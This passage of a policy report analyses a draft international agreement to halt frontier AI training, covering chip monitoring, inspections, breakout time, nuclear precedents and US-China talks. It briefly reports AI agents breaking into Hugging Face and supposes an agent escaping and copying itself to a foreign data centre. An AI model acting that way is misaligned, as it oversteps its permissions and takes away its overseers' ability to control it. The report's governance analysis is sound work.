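Evaders could also divide their chips into groups small enough to be exempt. Eight groups of 16 H100s would cost about $4 million and could perform 10²⁴ operations in about three months. Because distributed training is less efficient, they would need about four and a half months to match a model trained with that many operations at one site. The draft prohibits this by counting chips that work together as one cluster wherever they are, but enforcing the rule would require finding eight ordinary-looking rooms with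 a couple of servers each.

### Existing models and new chips

Declared sites could keep running existing models under continuous monitoring. Inspectors would use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and check declared work. They could also restrict how fast the chips communicate. If they still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. This rule protects the agreement if the monitoring technology is not ready, but it could be very expensive. Scher and colleagues expect that chips with secure built-in monitoring would take two to five more years to develop.

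The draft puts few controls on inference because Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence. They warned that this could change, and that monitoring what people do with a model is much harder than detecting the training of a new one. Less than a year later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. An agreement signed now might therefore have to control some inference from the start.

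This would also undermine the exemption for small clusters. Anyone with an exempt cluster of 16 H100s could run a leading open model without supervision and train it further, reaching the limit of 10²³ FLOP in about ten weeks. Scher and colleagues accept that it is not feasible to stop people from using models whose weights are already public. They suggest that the cluster limit might have to fall to eight chips, but then there would be even more clusters to find.

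New chips would be easier to control. Monitoring would begin in the factories that make processors and high-bandwidth memory and continue until the chips were installed at a declared site. A factory that could not be monitored would have to stop making AI chips. Normally, members could buy chips from one another and non-members would get none, which would give states a reason to join. The Executive Council could also cap annual production so that no state could build up a large reserve.

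Sales of chipmaking tools, even between members, would need the council's unanimous approval. The United States could therefore keep blocking sales of advanced lithography machines to China, and China could block sales to American factories. Neither country would accept this easily. Taiwan, where most of the chip factories are, poses a further problem because China does not recognise its government. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan has not joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts international nuclear inspections under an arrangement that includes the United States. They suggest a similar arrangement for AI chips.

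### Limits on research

A limit on compute does not stop progress if researchers keep finding better algorithms. If algorithms improve 3x a year, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP could match Grok 4 in less than six years. At 60x, the highest published estimate, it would take about 18 months. The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. It also restricts work on distributed training and faster AI chips.

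Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea" but see no alternative. They would permit work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, as long as it does not advance general abilities. Such work would be hard to identify, since a more efficient training method developed for drug discovery might work just as well for a chatbot.

To verify the ban, governments would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and tens of millions may have basic technical knowledge of AI. A large secret project would probably have to recruit some of those few hundred, and other states might notice them disappear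 from public life. A few unknown researchers with ordinary computers would be much harder to find.

The United States has restricted dangerous knowledge before. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even outside the government. Courts have not settled whether this is constitutional, because the government dropped the main test case in 1979. AI research is also far more open than weapons research was in 1946, and many people already know the methods.

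Barnett adds that limits on human researchers would be far less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves. Inspectors would then have to check what models were working on inside permitted data centres, which is the kind of inference monitoring the draft is meant to avoid.

### Inspection, enforcement and withdrawal

If a state suspected a hidden site, it could ask for a "challenge inspection", an idea Scher and colleagues took from the Chemical Weapons Convention. The host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Executive Council's approval, and each state could face up to 20 such inspections a year.

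The draft's inspection rule has a serious flaw. The council must approve every inspection by consensus, and its initial members are the United States and China, so each could veto inspections on its own territory without breaking the agreement. These are the two states whose cheating would matter most. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote against it. The draft could easily adopt a similar rule, although a council of two is too small for a useful vote.

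A refusal would still give the other side reason to be suspicious, and both countries would keep using satellites and spies. The draft also offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families. The asylum offer might matter more than formal inspections, because a secret data centre needs technicians, suppliers and researchers, and any one of them could report it.

States would normally respond to a violation with sanctions first. If those failed, they could take "Protective Actions", which include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centres. They could also take these actions against states that never joined. Members would promise not to retaliate against a proportionate action, and the council would review each one afterwards. But the council would need a consensus to condemn an action, so the United States and China could each block condemnation of its own actions.

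A state could leave after giving 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its covered clusters and chipmaking tools. A state that left in order to build superintelligence would have a strong reason to ignore that requirement. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and sanctions have not made it disarm. Scher and colleagues concede that the same could happen with AI.

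### Breakout time

The danger of a state withdrawing from the agreement depends on its breakout time, which is how long it would need to build a dangerous system. Other states must be able to detect the attempt, agree on a response and carry it out within that time.

The draft leaves the world's chips intact, so breakout could be fast. The chips at Colossus 2 could repeat Grok 4's training run in about ten days if they could all work on it at once. The million or so H100e that Chinese companies officially owned at the end of 2025 could do it in about two weeks. The draft gives an accused state five days to explain itself, and 24 hours to admit inspectors once the council has approved a visit. Even if the council approved the visit without delay, almost a week could pass before inspectors got in.

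In practice, other states would probably have more time. Inspectors at a declared site would notice if the owner expelled them or replaced slow network cables with fast ones. A dangerous system might also need far more compute than Grok 4. If it needed 100 times as much, training it on Colossus 2 would take 2.7 years, long enough for sanctions or sabotage. But nobody knows how much compute it would need, and a state that had secretly found better algorithms could need much less.

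Governments could make breakout slower by destroying chips and closing the factories that make them. Scher and colleagues think rebuilding the necessary infrastructure might then take a decade or more. They decided against this because people would lose the benefits of existing AI. They also suggest putting much of the hardware in third countries, or installing "mutual killswitches" that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's clusters. These switches would strongly deter cheating, but they would also let either country disable the other's AI services during an unrelated conflict, so neither is likely to accept them.

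### How governments could lose the option

The draft assumes that training dangerous AI takes a large cluster and that nobody has yet trained such a system. Barnett examines how these and other conditions could fail. He identifies fifteen developments in four groups and rates how hard each would be to reverse:

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
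| Control of hardware | | Governments cannot track existing chips; governments cannot track new chips | Owners defeat the monitoring |
| Training thresholds | Better algorithms; new methods and longer inference | Distributed training; research limits fail | |
| Dangerous models | Somebody develops one; somebody releases one; somebody releases one that can run on its own | | |
| Politics | | Society comes to depend on AI; alliances change or war breaks out | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; states do not enforce the rules |

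The spread of knowledge and software is the hardest development to reverse, because governments cannot recall either. Hardware problems are easier to undo, since inspectors can collect any chips they can find. Most of the political problems could disappear if leaders changed their minds, but if leaders waited for clear evidence of danger, an irreversible change might already have happened. Barnett therefore wants governments to prepare early, because such a change may come without warning.

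He recommends steps that would be useful even if a halt never happened. Governments could limit small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and promote cloud access, so that most chips stay in large data centres that are easy to track. They could also require location checks on new chips, keep chipmaking tools in countries likely to accept inspections, and share the locations of major data centres with rivals.

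Barnett works at MIRI and co-wrote the draft agreement with three others. His paper carefully lists what could go wrong with the plan, but it isn't an outsider's test of whether the plan would otherwise work.

### Nuclear treaties as a precedent

Supporters of a halt cite the START treaties (Strategic Arms Reduction Treaties) in response to the usual objection that rivals would never let each other inspect something as valuable as AI data centres. Under these treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, inspected each other's nuclear forces despite deep distrust. START I limited each side to 6,000 deployed warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers, and the two sides carried out hundreds of inspections in the first few years. Under the earlier INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could watch the gates of former missile factories for thirteen years and weigh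 large vehicles as they left.

These treaties show that hostile governments can accept intrusive inspections, but they are weaker evidence that inspections would work for chips. A ballistic missile has no ordinary commercial use, whereas the same AI chip can be used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model. Inspectors would therefore have to check how chips are used as well as count them.

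Civilian nuclear power is a closer comparison, since uranium can fuel power stations or bombs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 declared facilities with inspectors, seals and about 1,400 cameras. AI chips could be in many more places. There may be 10,000 to 30,000 data centres with enough power for 100 H100e, though many of them contain no AI chips. The draft also covers smaller clusters. Consolidating the chips would greatly reduce the number of sites, but inspectors would first have to find the small clusters.

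The large number of chips also makes cheating easier. The chips needed to repeat Grok 4's training run in 100 days make up only 0.7 per cent of the AI compute sold by the end of 2025. If the Soviet Union had hidden the same share of its permitted warheads, it would have had about 40 extra, which would hardly have changed the balance of power. Scher and colleagues believe that a single superintelligence anywhere could be a catastrophe, so they would need much more reliable verification than START did, for objects that are smaller and far more common.

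Military sites make this worse because the draft allows less intrusive checks at sensitive facilities, with more automatic monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors. States would probably not sign without this exception, but a state that wanted to cheat would put its chips in those facilities. Barnett suggests that satellite images, power lines and sales records could partly replace inspections there. Those methods might reveal a very large cluster on a base, but probably not one with a few thousand chips.

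The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 may be a better model than START. Its signatories could not reliably detect underground nuclear tests, so they banned only the other kinds. An AI agreement could begin with what states can check, such as training runs at sites with more than 10,000 H100e. This would slow the largest projects and give inspectors experience, but it would not satisfy anyone who thinks a smaller cluster could cause a catastrophe.

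### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang suggested in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states might restrain each other without a treaty. If one state came close to building an AI system that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would threaten to sabotage the project, perhaps by attacking its computers or data centres. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Like a treaty, it depends on concentrated compute, because a few huge data centres are easy to watch and attack.

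Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, argue that such a standoff would be stable only if states could clearly see and reliably disrupt each other's projects. Each project's security would also have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let in foreign intelligence agencies. They rate the risk of war as high under this arrangement and low under an agreed halt. They favour a halt, but readers who don't could also see why threats to bomb data centres might escalate.

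Another objection to sabotage is that states might disagree about when a project had become dangerous enough to attack. A cyberattack that interrupts a training run may also erase only the hour or so of work since the last save. To cause a long delay, the attacker would have to destroy a large number of chips, which probably means a military strike. If the developer had spread the run over a dozen sites, the attacker would have to hit several of them.

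Deterrence has the advantage over a treaty of not requiring the rival's consent. It would also exist alongside a treaty, since the draft ultimately relies on the same threats. The treaty would add agreed limits and regular inspections, making states less likely to attack because of a misunderstanding.

### What consolidation would cost

Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would sacrifice useful AI capabilities, give up the American lead, risk leaks of sensitive information and hurt industry and financial markets. The harm to industry and markets could be very large, because investors have paid for data centres expecting models to keep improving. OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for research and training, and most of that work would have to stop.

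Researchers outside large companies would lose much of their freedom. A British university that wanted to train a model with 10²³ FLOP, less than a thousandth of Grok 4's compute, would need written permission from both an American and a Chinese inspector. It could use only approved methods, so it might not be able to test a new idea. Developers could no longer publish new open models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, which would probably help prevent misuse but leave outside researchers with older models to study.

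Other states would depend on two powers, the United States and China, that they could not outvote. Several governments are paying for national AI clusters to reduce their dependence on the United States. Under the draft, these governments could keep their chips, but the two powers would decide what they could train. A council with more members would be fairer but would find it harder to decide quickly, so Scher and colleagues want to keep it small.

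The halt could give a few companies more power. If small owners had to move their chips into large data centres, many would become customers of the hyperscalers, which also sell competing AI services. The leading developers could keep selling their existing models, while the training limit would stop any newcomer from building one as good. Barnett's milder advice to favour cloud access over chip sales would have some of the same effect. Governments could reduce the harm by requiring cloud companies to serve all customers on equal terms, and perhaps by regulating their prices.

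Consolidating chips would also make them better targets. Scher and colleagues count this as an advantage, since other states could disable the chips of a state that broke the agreement. But terrorists or an enemy in an ordinary war could attack the same sites. An attack would do more damage if hospitals and businesses relied on models running there.

The agreement would give governments detailed knowledge of who trains models and where AI researchers work, which an authoritarian government could use against its critics. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge a "significant expansion of international governmental authority over AI development". Scher and colleagues argue that the alternative is worse, because superintelligence could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built.

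Whether the benefits outweigh these drawbacks depends mostly on how likely a catastrophe is. In a 2023 survey cited by Scher and colleagues, 38 per cent of respondents who had published at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, from AI that outperforms people at every task. Someone who shares that view may well find the drawbacks acceptable. Someone who puts the chance at one in a million would reasonably reject the agreement, but might still accept less burdensome steps such as tracking new chips.

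### What governments and companies have agreed

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to adopt their agreement soon. They sketch a gradual path in which the United States and China would first make joint declarations, then set up secure channels between officials. The two countries would then tell each other about their most consequential AI systems, data centre locations and largest planned training runs, and binding limits would come later.

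The two countries have taken some of the early steps. In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to begin a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

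Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the channel would let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents. He also expected the two countries to share good practice in testing models before release, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that Bessent warned against illusions about the two countries' differences on AI.

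Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Neither country could confirm the other's compliance by counting chips, because the agreement concerns how armed forces use AI.

If an agent escaped from an American company and copied itself to a Chinese data centre, an incident channel would give American officials someone to call, but they could not require China to switch off the machines. The two governments do not seem to have agreed to declare data centres, announce training runs or admit inspectors.

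Companies have promised even less about compute. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators to work within AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Evaluators could help outsiders learn what a company's clusters are doing, but only if the company let them see the clusters' records.

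Later that month six companies, including these two, signed a voluntary White House accord with President Trump. The Associated Press described it as a form of self-policing. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. As reported, neither the accord nor Amodei's proposal limits training compute or requires companies to declare their chips.

The main American policy on China's compute is still unilateral. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Such restrictions could make a later agreement easier to verify, because China would have fewer chips to account for. But they also give China a reason to hide the chips it has and to build factories that no foreign inspector has seen.
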